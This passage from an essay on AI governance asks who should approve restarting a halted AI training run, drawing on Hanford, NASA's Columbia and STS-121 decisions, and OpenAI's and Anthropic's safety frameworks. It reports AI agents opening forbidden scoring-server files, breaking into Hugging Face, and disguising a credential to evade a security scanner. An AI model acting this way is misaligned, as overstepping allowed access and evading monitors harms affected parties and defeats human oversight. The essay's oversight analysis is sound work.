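The engineer who stopped the work may be off shift, on holiday or working for a competitor when the manager wants to resume. If her consent is no longer required when she is away, the manager need only wait for her shift to end, and if it is no longer required when she leaves the team, he has a reason to move her. If it is always required, the run might never restart. At Hanford, the Department of Energy passed an absent worker's say to representatives. When the worker was away because of vacation, training or a shift change, the supervisor had to explain the resolution to the safety representative and the union safety representative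 before work resumed, and the representatives then had to discuss it with the worker. A worker who wanted to remain anonymous could act through a representative from the start.

A developer without a union would have to create this role, perhaps by having the engineers on the night rota elect two or three colleagues to it. The same people could decide whether to consent when monitoring software, rather than a person, stopped the work. The representative will know only what the engineer wrote down, so the engineer's note needs to state the concern in a form that someone else can check, such as "Agents opened files on the scoring server against instructions, cause unknown." The representative can then refuse consent until the cause is known, without having seen the logs that night.

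The most serious objection to requiring consent is that pressure from superiors can make it worthless while leaving the paperwork in order. The engineer's manager may influence her pay and her next project. Without threatening her, he can mention the launch, say that three other people are happy with the fix, and ask whether she really wants to hold everyone up. In the beryllium case at Hanford, nobody disclosed why the worker had thought the controls inadequate, so an outsider can't tell whether the managers addressed the concern or wore the worker down.

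Laws against reprisals work much better against an open act such as dismissal than against a disappointing performance review eight months later. Ontario forbids employers to dismiss, discipline or intimidate a worker for acting under the province's workplace safety act, and if a worker complains to the labour board, the employer must prove that it did not do so. *Section 10 of The Swedish Work Environment Act* prohibits anyone from hindering safety representatives in their duties.

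Letting an elected representative give or withhold consent helps more, because the representative's position depends on colleagues rather than on the manager. It also prevents the manager from settling the matter alone with the engineer who stopped the work. But the representative won't know everything the engineer knows, and still works for the company. A developer can keep more of the engineer's knowledge in the decision by having her and the representative meet the manager together, and by having her write down which fact changed her mind before the run restarts. If she can write only that the manager seemed confident, the representative should withhold consent.

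## An independent reviewer inside the organization

The engineer who halted the run may lack the expertise to judge whether it can safely resume, and her manager has a launch date to meet. The company can instead give the decision to an employee who has the expertise and is not involved in the launch. NASA has tried several versions of this arrangement, and investigators and reporters have documented in some detail how they worked.

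### The parts of independence

A reviewer is independent to the extent that the people whose work she checks can't influence what she finds. Several things protect her from their influence. She reports to someone other than the head of the project. Her salary and equipment come from a budget the project doesn't control. Her pay and reputation don't depend on when the project finishes. She can get the evidence without asking the project for it. Nobody she has refused can dismiss her or move her to another job.

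A company can provide four of these and lose most of the benefit by leaving out the fifth. Suppose the reviewer in the invented case reports to the company's chief lawyer, has her own budget and no launch bonus, and can be dismissed only by the board, but has to ask the manager for the logs. He will send the ones about the leaked password, because he thinks the password was the problem. She will probably clear the run in good faith, based on the same evidence that convinced him.

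An independent reviewer's power over a restart depends on the organization's rules. If she only advises, the manager can restart the run without her agreement. If the rules require her signature, the run stays down until she signs, even when she is ill or hasn't finished reading the logs. Under a middle arrangement, which NASA has relied on a good deal, her objection sends the decision to someone more senior than the manager, who can still approve the restart.

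### Columbia: reviewers who lived off the programme

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and made a hole in the left wing, which let in superheated air during re-entry. In explaining the accident, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gave as much weight to NASA's organization as to the foam.

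NASA had an earlier reason to stop and investigate. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster rocket on another flight. At the review before the next launch, managers restated earlier assessments of foam loss and kept flying. Columbia's last flight came after that launch. When the strike on Columbia was discovered, the chair of the mission management team asked for the reasoning behind the earlier clearance and called it "lousy" in an e-mail.

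NASA had safety staff who should have caught this. But each programme bought their services from NASA's field centres, so the shuttle programme decided how much checking to pay for and funded the checkers' jobs. The official who ran the pre-launch safety review for headquarters also advised the shuttle programme on safety, so he was assessing his own work. The safety staff lacked the means to do detailed analyses themselves, so they could either approve the programme's engineering or argue against it in a committee where the other side "almost always has more information and analytic capability".

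While Columbia was in orbit, engineers studying the foam strike asked for pictures of the wing, and managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without pictures that might have shown the damage. The safety staff in the meetings said very little. The accident investigation board thought NASA had the burden of proof backwards, since operations this risky should have to be proved safe.

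One accident can't establish that better-funded safety staff would have spoken up. Some of the most worried people during the flight were engineers outside the safety organization, and their e-mails never reached the mission's managers, so part of the problem was how NASA passed messages upwards. The finding about evidence is firmer, because safety staff who can't run a test have to rely on the programme's account of the result. After the accident the board tested the wing panels itself, and it argued that in a sound organization NASA's own safety experts would have had the authority to do so.

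The board recommended an independent technical engineering authority, funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Only this authority would grant waivers, which are permissions to fly despite an unmet technical requirement. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for Flightglobal. The shuttle had 3,233 waivers for components whose failure would destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, more than a third of which NASA had not reviewed in ten years.

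The authority would also verify launch readiness itself and decide what counted as an anomaly. The power to define an anomaly may matter most at an AI developer, because a manager who can record an incident as a misplaced password, rather than as agents going where they had been instructed not to go, may never need anyone's clearance to resume.

### Formal dissent at NASA

NASA built its system of technical authority on this recommendation, according to its *Technical Authority FAQs*. NASA first put the authority in the chief engineer's office. In a report that SpaceRef published, a task group on the shuttle's return to flight thought this met the board's intent.

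NASA's (2024) rules for space flight programmes, issued for a year from December 2024, provide for technical authorities in engineering, safety, and health. These authorities are funded from outside the programme, and those at NASA's field centres have their performance rated by their centre's management. A programme needs their formal agreement before accepting a remaining safety risk. If human life is at stake, the people who will take the risk, or their spokesperson, must also consent.

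NASA's rules appear to require a signature, but they also let a programme manager go ahead during a serious disagreement with a technical authority. NASA prefers the two to settle the matter first, but the manager may "proceed at risk" while the dispute continues if he considers this to be in the programme's best interest. The next level of management on each side must then be told. The rules don't explain how this permission fits with the requirement for agreement on safety risks. A programme manager must also agree to the appointment of the engineering authority who will check his programme.

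At NASA, anyone on a team, not just a technical authority, can raise a formal dissent. If there is time, the dissenter and the other side write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. They send this to the next level of management and notify the level above that. Management must give the dissenter a written decision, which the dissenter can appeal upwards as far as the Administrator, who heads the agency. Technical authorities guide dissents through the process, according to NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023).

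This procedure is better than what most engineers have, because it guarantees an answer from someone who didn't make the original decision and it leaves a record. But a dissent doesn't automatically stop the work. The Administrator delegates power to the technical authorities and also has final responsibility for the programmes, so the separate reporting lines protect a reviewer only from people below the Administrator.

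### The decision to fly Discovery in 2006

In June 2006 a dispute reached that point. In July 2005 the shuttle Discovery had flown the first mission after the Columbia accident, and its tank had shed a one-pound piece of foam. NASA removed the part the foam came from and didn't fly again for almost a year, so the next flight, STS-121, was a resumption after a safety problem.

The remaining worry was the ice/frost ramps, foam covers over 37 brackets on the fuel tank. Spaceflight Now reported that a large chunk of a new design blew off in a wind tunnel, while the old design shed only a little. Managers decided to keep the old ramps for a few flights. NASA formally rated the danger "probable/catastrophic", meaning that foam from the ramps would probably cause catastrophic damage at some point in about 100 flights (Harwood, 2006, *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*).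 No shuttle had flown with a system in that category before.

At a two-day flight readiness review that ended on June 17, chief engineer Chris Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor recommended against launching STS-121, but the rest of the review board voted to go ahead. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reported that a propulsion engineering group from three NASA centres had also called the risk unacceptable.

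Scolese and O'Connor wanted NASA to redesign the ramps first, because foam might damage Discovery so badly that it couldn't return. But they believed the astronauts could return safely, as they said in a joint statement that NASA (2006) released. If Discovery couldn't return, the crew could wait on the International Space Station for another shuttle, Atlantis, to fetch them. Managers expected to have Atlantis ready about six weeks after a call for rescue, and the station could support everyone for about 82 days. O'Connor conceded, though, that Atlantis would have to fly with the same ramps.

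NASA Administrator Michael Griffin gave his reasons at the *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006). He rejected the "probable" rating because the shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps and they had never caused the loss of a vehicle. He thought a hasty redesign might be worse than the old ramps, and NASA needed flight data to improve them. He also had to finish the space station before the shuttle retired in 2010. Waiting might mean squeezing six flights into the last year, which he didn't think was smart.

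Griffin's statistical argument was weaker than it sounded. He doubted that a catastrophe was probable over the next 16 flights, but the engineers' rating covered about 100. If "probable" means an even chance over 100 flights, the risk is about 0.7% per flight, and 114 flights without a loss from this cause would happen about 45% of the time. The clean record is therefore only weak evidence against the rating. On the same assumption, however, the risk of losing Discovery on this one flight was below 1%, which would have been a better argument for launching.

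Griffin's point about the schedule is stronger. A reviewer with no stake in the schedule may also ignore the dangers that a delay creates later, when people have to hurry. Griffin said his two advisers weren't paid to worry about schedule risk four years ahead, but he was. He regarded everything they told him as advice, and said NASA wouldn't need an Administrator if everyone had to agree before a launch.

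Scolese and O'Connor both crossed out the statement of concurrence on the flight certificate and wrote their own. *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006) reproduces their notes. Scolese wrote that he remained "no go" because the vehicle could be lost, but that he wouldn't appeal because the crew could take refuge on the space station. O'Connor wrote much the same, and added that he concurred with proceeding now that the Administrator had accepted the risk.

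O'Connor later explained that there was nobody left to appeal to. A dissent would normally have led to a second review at a higher level, but Griffin had attended this review and formally accepted the risk there, before anyone signed the certificate. O'Connor also thought the danger was only just unacceptable, and he had voted no partly to make sure the decision reached the highest level.

Discovery flew in July 2006 and landed safely. One safe flight is almost no evidence about a risk of this size, so the outcome doesn't show that Griffin was right.

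The two refusals helped make the Administrator take responsibility for the decision and defend it in public. Wayne Hale, who managed the shuttle programme, had recommended flying but didn't think a programme manager should accept this risk alone. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* called it unprecedented to launch after such a finding from both offices. But the reviewers could not make NASA fix the ramps first, as they had asked.

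A veto might not have kept Discovery on the ground. O'Connor knew that his vote would only move the decision upwards. If a no vote had meant months of delay, he might have weighed the crew's refuge and the narrow margin differently, and signed. Requiring a signature changes how the reviewer behaves as well as what the manager can do, and some reviewers will object less often when an objection has greater consequences.

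### The case for a required signature

AI developers already have internal reviewers of a sort, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a government AI project goes further by dividing the job between two groups. Internal auditors scrutinize how the project manages risk, while a separate monitoring team, which doesn't manage the risks itself, estimates the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. Both groups receive reports of dangerous capabilities at the same level as the leadership does, which makes it harder for the leadership to filter what the groups see. She also wants a dissent channel that resolves disputes rather than just logging them, with a surrogate to speak for anyone who wants to stay anonymous.

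Her plan gives binding authority to a board of technical experts empowered by Congress. A private company has no such board, and an audit or a probability estimate won't by itself keep a run stopped. A company could adopt the auditors and the monitoring team and still let the manager restart at ten, so it would also need a rule that the run can't resume without an independent reviewer's signature. The argument for that rule has five premises, some more secure than others.

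One premise, which is hard to dispute, is that whoever runs the work has a reason to believe it is safe, even when acting in good faith. The space shuttle's managers had seen foam come off many times without disaster, and they had flights to launch.

The reviewer must also be able to learn enough to judge the restart without delaying it longer than the company can tolerate. In the invented case she needs two days, but the review could take weeks if nobody can explain why the agents opened the files. The manager wouldn't know why either, so the review would only have revealed a gap in understanding that already existed.

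An internal reviewer should be able to review a safety halt sooner than an outsider could, because she already has an account on the company's systems and knows the people and the code. That advantage would shrink if the company gave an outside evaluator the same access in advance.

The case for requiring the reviewer's signature depends on advice alone being too weak, and the evidence from NASA on this is mixed. Griffin listened to his advisers, but in a room that held about 250 people, with overflow rooms, and he then faced the press. A manager at an AI company can set advice aside in a chat message that three people read. When fewer people see the decision, the reviewer has more need of the power to block resumption by refusing to sign.

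Finally, a wrong refusal must usually do less harm than a wrong clearance. Griffin's worry about later haste applies here, because a team that loses a week may cut pre-release tests to recover it. The company can avoid much of that by moving the launch date, and the delay is still less dangerous than resuming a run that rewards its agents for evading restrictions.

The premises therefore support requiring the reviewer's signature when a halt concerns unexplained behaviour by the model or a breach of its containment. A manager can clear false alarms and disk failures alone. Someone other than the manager has to decide which kind of halt it is, because the manager would tend to classify halts as the kind he can clear himself.

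### Shares, evidence and scarce people

A reviewer inside the company depends on it for her living, and at an AI developer she may well own shares in it. Scolese and O'Connor held no shares that depended on Discovery's launch. A developer could pay its reviewers entirely in cash and require the board's consent to dismiss them. This would remove the most obvious pressures, but a reviewer would still eat lunch with the researchers and probably share their belief that the company ought to win. Griffin described his two dissenting advisers as long and valued friends, and the friendship evidently survived their votes, but some reviewers will not want to take that risk. These remaining pressures are a good reason to want an outsider's agreement as well when a mistaken restart could do great harm outside the company.

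The reviewer's dependence on the research team for evidence is easier to reduce. She needs direct access to the logs and enough computing power to run her own tests. She could run the latest saved copy of the model in a sealed environment with a dummy scoring server and see whether its agents search for the files again. If they do, closing off the real server hasn't solved the problem. She learns less if they don't, because the model may behave differently in the test. She will still need the researchers to explain how the scoring works, and she should be able to question them separately, without their manager choosing who answers.

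There may not be enough people qualified to do this review. When foam struck the space shuttle Columbia, Boeing had recently moved its analysis of debris strikes from California to Houston, and few experienced engineers had been willing to relocate. The Houston engineers assessed a piece of foam about 400 times larger than anything their software was designed for, and nobody asked the California team for help. An independent reviewer who doesn't understand reinforcement learning could make a similar mistake in good faith.

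A developer would do better to hire a few permanent reviewers than to borrow researchers for a year or two, because borrowed researchers will hesitate to refuse people they expect to work for again. It should reserve the permanent reviewers for the most serious halts. An AI model could help them search the logs, provided it isn't the model under review. If the company can't find anyone qualified, it shouldn't let the manager approve the restart in the reviewer's place, because a shortage of reviewers doesn't make the run safer.

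Requiring two signatures can also mean that nobody takes responsibility. The manager may accept a doubtful repair, expecting the reviewer to catch any mistake, while the reviewer signs because they trust the manager's knowledge of the system. Every organization attached to a shuttle mission took part in the flight readiness process, yet they missed the danger from the foam. NASA's rules are meant to prevent this by keeping the programme manager fully responsible whatever the technical authorities do.

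Having the two people sign for different things would help more. The manager could sign that the repair works and that he accepts the remaining risk. The reviewer could sign that the evidence explains why the agents opened the files, and that the saved copy predates the behaviour. If the agents go back to the scoring server the following week, the company will know which of those statements to examine first.

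## Executives and the board: what AI developers' rules provide

OpenAI's published rules don't require either of those signatures before a halted run restarts. Under the rules, the chief executive makes final decisions about severe risks, an internal group advises him, and the board can reverse his decisions afterwards. The rules deal mostly with releases, so it isn't obvious how far they apply to a restart.

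### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Before the company releases a model that might have reached a dangerous level of capability, staff write one report on the test results and another on the planned safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group reads both and can recommend release, ask for more testing or propose stronger safeguards. The group sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person he designates. Leadership makes all final decisions and accepts any remaining risk.

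Leadership may decide without waiting for the group, and the framework states that the group has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. Members may still be candid, but leadership can replace one who objects too often when that member's term ends.

For releases, this at least means that a group with a company-wide view normally reviews the evidence first. The framework has no equivalent step for restarts. If a severe risk develops suddenly, the group can fast-track its review of a report while its chair works out an immediate response with leadership. That could well lead to a halt, but the framework has no rule on who ends it.

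In the invented case, the framework probably would not apply if the manager restarted the run at ten. It concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it covers models still in training mainly when OpenAI expects them to pose such a risk before release. Opening some files on a scoring server, as the agents did, is far less serious. The engineer could report a suspected breach of the framework through the company's procedure for raising concerns and ask for a summary of any recommendation the group had made about the model, but neither step would keep the run stopped.

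The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions and demand reports. The board itself can reverse a decision or order a different course. The clause granting this power isn't limited to releases, so it should also cover restarting a halted run. But the board can use the power only after leadership has decided, and only if the directors learn about the halt.

It is also unclear how much specialist help the Safety Advisory Group still has. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If the newspaper was right, the group has lost some of the people best placed to tell it when a repair is inadequate.

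### The one halt the framework orders

The framework requires development to stop when a model reaches the level OpenAI calls Critical for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI that improves itself. The halt lasts until OpenAI has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard".

OpenAI can therefore meet the stated condition for ending the halt by writing a standard. Other parts of the framework are more demanding and require the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but leadership makes the final judgement about that too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (ailabwatch, April 2025) called the new version clearly better than the old one but not much of a commitment, because its sections on safeguards don't state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. An approver who has to find a risk "sufficiently"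 small can approve a restart on rather weak evidence and still comply.

OpenAI had to apply these rules in 2026. On the evening of August 6, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra as its first Critical model and described the stronger safeguards this required. OpenAI itself decided that the model was Critical, wrote the safeguards and judged whether they were sufficient.

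OpenAI doesn't seem to have treated this as a formality. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that in mid-August a significant number of the company's Astra-related and cyber-related research jobs were still on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with their work until it met the requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. This is a good default rule because it favours the halt, but an executive's remark to the press doesn't bind the company to follow it next time.

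In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On August 18, 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Two weeks later it designated Astra under the old text, and by early December it had not published a new one.

OpenAI has published some of what a new framework might contain. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that the company should require structured safety documentation before continuing any RL run on its most advanced models, and promised a framework to codify the practice. Restarting a halted run would naturally count as continuing it. Under this requirement, the manager in the invented case would have to produce a written argument before ten o'clock, and he would find it hard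 to leave out why the agents had opened the files.

Under the stage-by-stage safety reviews that OpenAI described in November, staff may take decisions to the Safety Advisory Group, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The word "may" allows some decisions never to reach the group, so it matters who makes the routine ones. Under the Control Room system, any research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, so whoever approves those cases will have more everyday power over restarts than any director.

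### The document written for regulators

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, sets out how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called the "foundation" of its approach when it announced the new document. The new framework's threshold for severe harm is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It mostly covers released models, and covers internal ones only for the risk that they get around the company's oversight.

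If the remaining risk is acceptable, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use". The document does not specify who approves it, and for more detail refers to the same appendix of the Preparedness Framework that gives leadership the final say. OpenAI must record why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. After a halt, a reviewer could use this record to check whether any of those conditions had occurred.

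The section on safety incidents comes closest to addressing restarts. Response teams contain the incident and investigate its root cause, scope and effects. After the investigation, the company puts longer-term fixes in place. The document doesn't require work to stay stopped until investigators have found the cause.

OpenAI's framework makes no specific promise about restarts. This has some legal importance because California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, in a provision quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). An OpenAI manager who lifted a halt before anyone knew what went wrong would not be breaking any specific commitment about restarts in the framework.

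For the EU, the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees severe risks. A parent company ordinarily chooses its subsidiary's directors, so they would probably not keep a model stopped if the parent wanted to run it.

### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

The committee initially had little independence. OpenAI created it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was therefore helping to advise the board on how well his own management handled safety. Five of the company's technical leaders were also members, including the heads of security and preparedness.

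In September 2024 OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent oversight committee without Sam Altman, the chief executive. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The company said the committee, along with the full board, would have the authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

The committee's position changed again in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan for a year and obtained commitments in return for not opposing it. Under those commitments, the committee belongs to the Foundation's board and can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the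 release. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.

The committee oversees more than it has express power to halt. The OpenAI Foundation describes it as governing safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, which must include training. But the 2024 announcement and the 2025 commitments both describe its power to delay or halt as a power over releases.

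If management wanted to restart a training run that the committee thought unsafe, the committee could argue that keeping the run stopped is a safeguard it may require, since halting a release is only the most drastic example given of such a safeguard. It could also ask the full board to reverse the restart under the Preparedness Framework. The framework predates the reorganization and refers simply to "the Board", but OpenAI now has two boards, both chaired by Bret Taylor. The term presumably now means the Foundation's board, which controls the corporation.

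Or the committee could let the run go ahead and warn management that it will block the release. Management would have reason to take the warning seriously, because a company has little reason to spend heavily on training a model it can't sell. But the warning would not prevent harm during training. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face long before anyone could have vetoed a launch. If the committee had an explicit power over restarts, it would not have to argue about its authority during an incident.

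In 2026 Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on how to make AI systems do what people intend, and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. If the engineer's halt reached the committee, he would know to ask whether the scoring had rewarded the agents for opening those files, which most company directors wouldn't think to ask. He is also a non-voting observer on the corporation's board, so he should hear about commercial pressure to restart before a decision is made. The Foundation says that in his role as an adviser to the government's AI standards centre, he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

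### Anthropic and the other developers

In an early version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart to the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic acknowledged that compliance might require research breakthroughs, because developers could not yet give positive evidence that a sufficiently advanced model was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic took this to imply a commitment to pause if its models' capabilities advanced faster than the evidence of their safety, but that the policy also let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious competitor was overtaking it.

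Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force in 2025, a designated Responsible Scaling Officer had to approve relevant decisions on training and release, and shared responsibility with the chief executive for the most important judgements about a model's capabilities. OpenAI's rules give no named person other than the chief executive a formal part in approving training. But Anthropic's officer was an employee who could also hold another senior job in the company, and the policy's text did not shield the officer from the chief executive as NASA shields its technical authorities from a programme's budget.

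Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which replaced the previous version in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development when safeguards are inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This affects restarts as well as halts. A promise to stop until adequate safeguards exist also sets the condition for resuming work, and an employee can point out that the safeguards aren't there yet. If the halt depends on the company's lead, management could reasonably argue for ending it because a rival has caught up, even though nothing about the model has changed. Anthropic has a serious argument for the change, which is that a careful developer that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. But the change means that the reasons for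 restarting can come from outside the laboratory, where the engineer who called the halt can't check them.

Anthropic also has an unusual body above its management, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic, which designed the trust to choose a majority of the company's directors over time. The trustees can influence a single restart only indirectly, through the directors, who supervise the chief executive. Directors could be more willing to back a refusal to restart because they know that the people who appointed them don't gain from a launch. But replacing a director takes far longer than restarting a run, so the trust can do little about a restart that management plans for the same morning.

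METR compared the policies of twelve developers in December 2025. Eight, including Google DeepMind's and Meta's, contained conditions for halting development. xAI's policy had conditions for halting a release but none for halting development, so it would have had little bearing on a stopped training run.

Google DeepMind's policy is based on critical capability levels, at which a model could do severe harm unless the company adds protections. An internal governance body then has to accept the safety case before general release. Meta commits to stopping development if a model reaches its highest risk level and the company can't reduce the risk, and it leaves approval for release to a leadership team. Meta's commitment implies that development could resume once the company found a way to reduce the risk, but the people most likely to report finding one are those who have been waiting to resume.

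### A board designed to clear restarts

Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a government-led AI project gives a board a much more direct role in restarts. A junior technical staff member who thinks a model is becoming dangerous contacts the duty officer, a post that senior staff fill in turn. The duty officer can halt the run without anyone else's agreement. While on duty, the officer stays away from the model in case it has learned to manipulate people.

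The person who called the halt might then have an hour to send a written justification to the project's compliance and risk monitoring teams. If the teams find the threat credible, the matter goes within several more hours to the board and a designated official in the executive branch. If nobody below the board resolves the concern, the board decides whether to resume training or extend the halt.

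The safety case that the board hears before a restart must include a plan for emergencies after the model enters internal use. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests simple majorities for low-risk, easily reversed decisions, such as changes to reporting requirements, and a supermajority for more consequential ones, including a restart. If a five-member board required two-thirds, four members would have to vote for the restart, so any two could block it by voting no or being absent.

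The model for this board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees US nuclear weapons sites. It has up to five members, all experts in nuclear safety. The president appoints them and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can be from the same party. It makes recommendations that the Department of Energy must respond to but can reject. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to make the decisions of the board she proposes binding, and thinks its members should have the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors.

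She would also limit the board to questions of technical safety and leave strategy to other officials. She concedes that the line isn't sharp, since members who worry about a foreign rival may tolerate more risk without realizing it. The restriction is still worth having, because a member who votes to restart for strategic reasons would have to present them as technical ones, and expert colleagues might notice.

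The plan doesn't make clear which restarts the board would see. One passage requires a safety case before training resumes, which suggests that the board clears every restart. Another says that the project should aim to settle concerns at lower levels and send the board only those that remain unsettled. Under the second arrangement, the manager in the invented case could cancel the password, declare the matter settled and restart without the board hearing of it. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against hasty patches, because carelessly correcting a model's bad behaviour can teach it to deceive its trainers or to seek rewards without doing the task. Somebody who doesn't work for the manager would therefore have to confirm that a concern was settled.

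She also accepts that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project will probably have to pause. A single national project could pause more easily than a company can because it would have no domestic competitors, which she lists among its main advantages.

### Whether a company's board should have to agree

A company's directors are legally responsible for overseeing its management, which is a good reason for them to decide on the most dangerous restarts. If a restarted run did serious damage, courts, regulators and shareholders would ask what the board had known. A director who had voted for the restart couldn't claim she hadn't been told about it, so she would have a personal reason to read the evidence before voting. Directors who only review decisions afterwards can more easily remain uninformed.

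Outside directors also face less pressure from the schedule than anyone else in the company. They don't manage the run, their standing doesn't depend on an upcoming launch, and they don't work alongside the researchers disappointed by the halt. Some may own shares, however, and can therefore care a great deal about the company's value even if they are indifferent to the launch date.

The best argument for requiring the board's approval is that the board has power over the chief executive. If an internal reviewer refuses to sign, the chief executive may change the rule that requires her signature. At NASA, the two officials who opposed the shuttle launch in 2006 had nobody to appeal to once the Administrator had accepted the risk. In a company, the board can still tell the chief executive to wait, and dismiss him if he refuses.

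OpenAI's history shows the risk of relying on dismissal. In November 2023 its board removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within five days he was back as chief executive, after most of the staff had threatened to leave, and three of the four directors who removed him lost their seats. A board that can stop a restart only by firing the chief executive will rarely stop one. Directors can use a right to withhold clearance much more easily, because the run stays paused while they deliberate and nobody has to resign. This is the main reason to put that right in the rules in advance instead of relying on the board's general authority.

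The most obvious objection to having directors authorize a restart is that it would be slow, since full boards often meet only a few times a year and their members have other jobs. But a halt can continue while a board gathers, and a committee can keep two or three members on call. OpenAI's management reached its conclusion about Astra in August within days of the test results. Directors who had the reviewer's findings could probably decide in an afternoon whether to restart a run.

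The larger problem is the number of halts. Monitoring software that pages people about every suspected breach could cause more halts than any committee could examine, and directors who saw them all would soon approve restarts without reading the reports. The board should see only the few halts that involve an escape, serious unexplained behaviour by a model, or a disagreement between the manager and the reviewer, and someone outside the project has to select them.

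Directors also depend on management for information, and executives could repeat the manager's mistake about the password even in an honest summary. An expert member such as Christiano helps, but he can only ask about events that somebody reports to him.

The committee could reduce that dependence in several ways. The reviewer could report to it directly, with no executive in the room, and the engineer or her representative could attend. The committee could hire a small technical staff with its own access to the logs. It could also ask to see the work of the outside groups that OpenAI began admitting in November 2026, as announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. None of these steps would cost much compared with a training run, though management may well resent them. A board that takes none of them adds no knowledge to the decision when it approves a restart.

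Directors' financial duties are harder to avoid. Directors of an ordinary company are expected to serve its shareholders' interests, and a long halt costs shareholders money. Directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance those interests against the public's, which permits caution but doesn't require it. OpenAI's commitments to the two attorneys general go further by excluding profit from safety decisions.

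Even so, the Foundation owns a large share of the corporation that its committee oversees. Its wealth, and presumably the size of its charitable grants, rises and falls with OpenAI's value. A director could also sincerely believe that OpenAI's mission would suffer if a less careful company got ahead, and vote to restart for that reason rather than for profit. A duty to consider only the mission doesn't rule out that argument. Hastings-Woodhouse's restriction would help, because directors who may ask only whether the evidence shows that the run is safe to resume couldn't treat a competitor's progress as a reason to restart.

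A developer could amend its framework without waiting for Congress. A halt after an escape, or after a model does something serious that nobody can explain, would then continue until a committee of outside directors had heard the reviewer and agreed to the restart. If the agents in the invented case had reached another company's computers, two or three directors would be reading the reviewer's findings on the third morning, nineteen days before the launch.

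## How AI developers restarted work in 2026

OpenAI halted work on its most advanced models several times in 2026 and restarted most of it within weeks. In its posts of July 20, August 18, August 26 and September 1, OpenAI described what it repaired, often in detail, but didn't name anyone who approved a restart. Anthropic also halted cyber evaluations and RL environments (simulated settings where a model practises tasks), according to its post of August 31.

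One of OpenAI's restarts led within days to the break-in at Hugging Face.

### The long-horizon model

By early summer, OpenAI had begun limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which it credits with disproving a conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. In one session it disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognize it.

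After OpenAI withdrew access to the model, its engineers built new tests from the failures they had seen and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. They also added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of checking each action separately. They then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. On that basis, OpenAI restored limited access. By July 20, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention.

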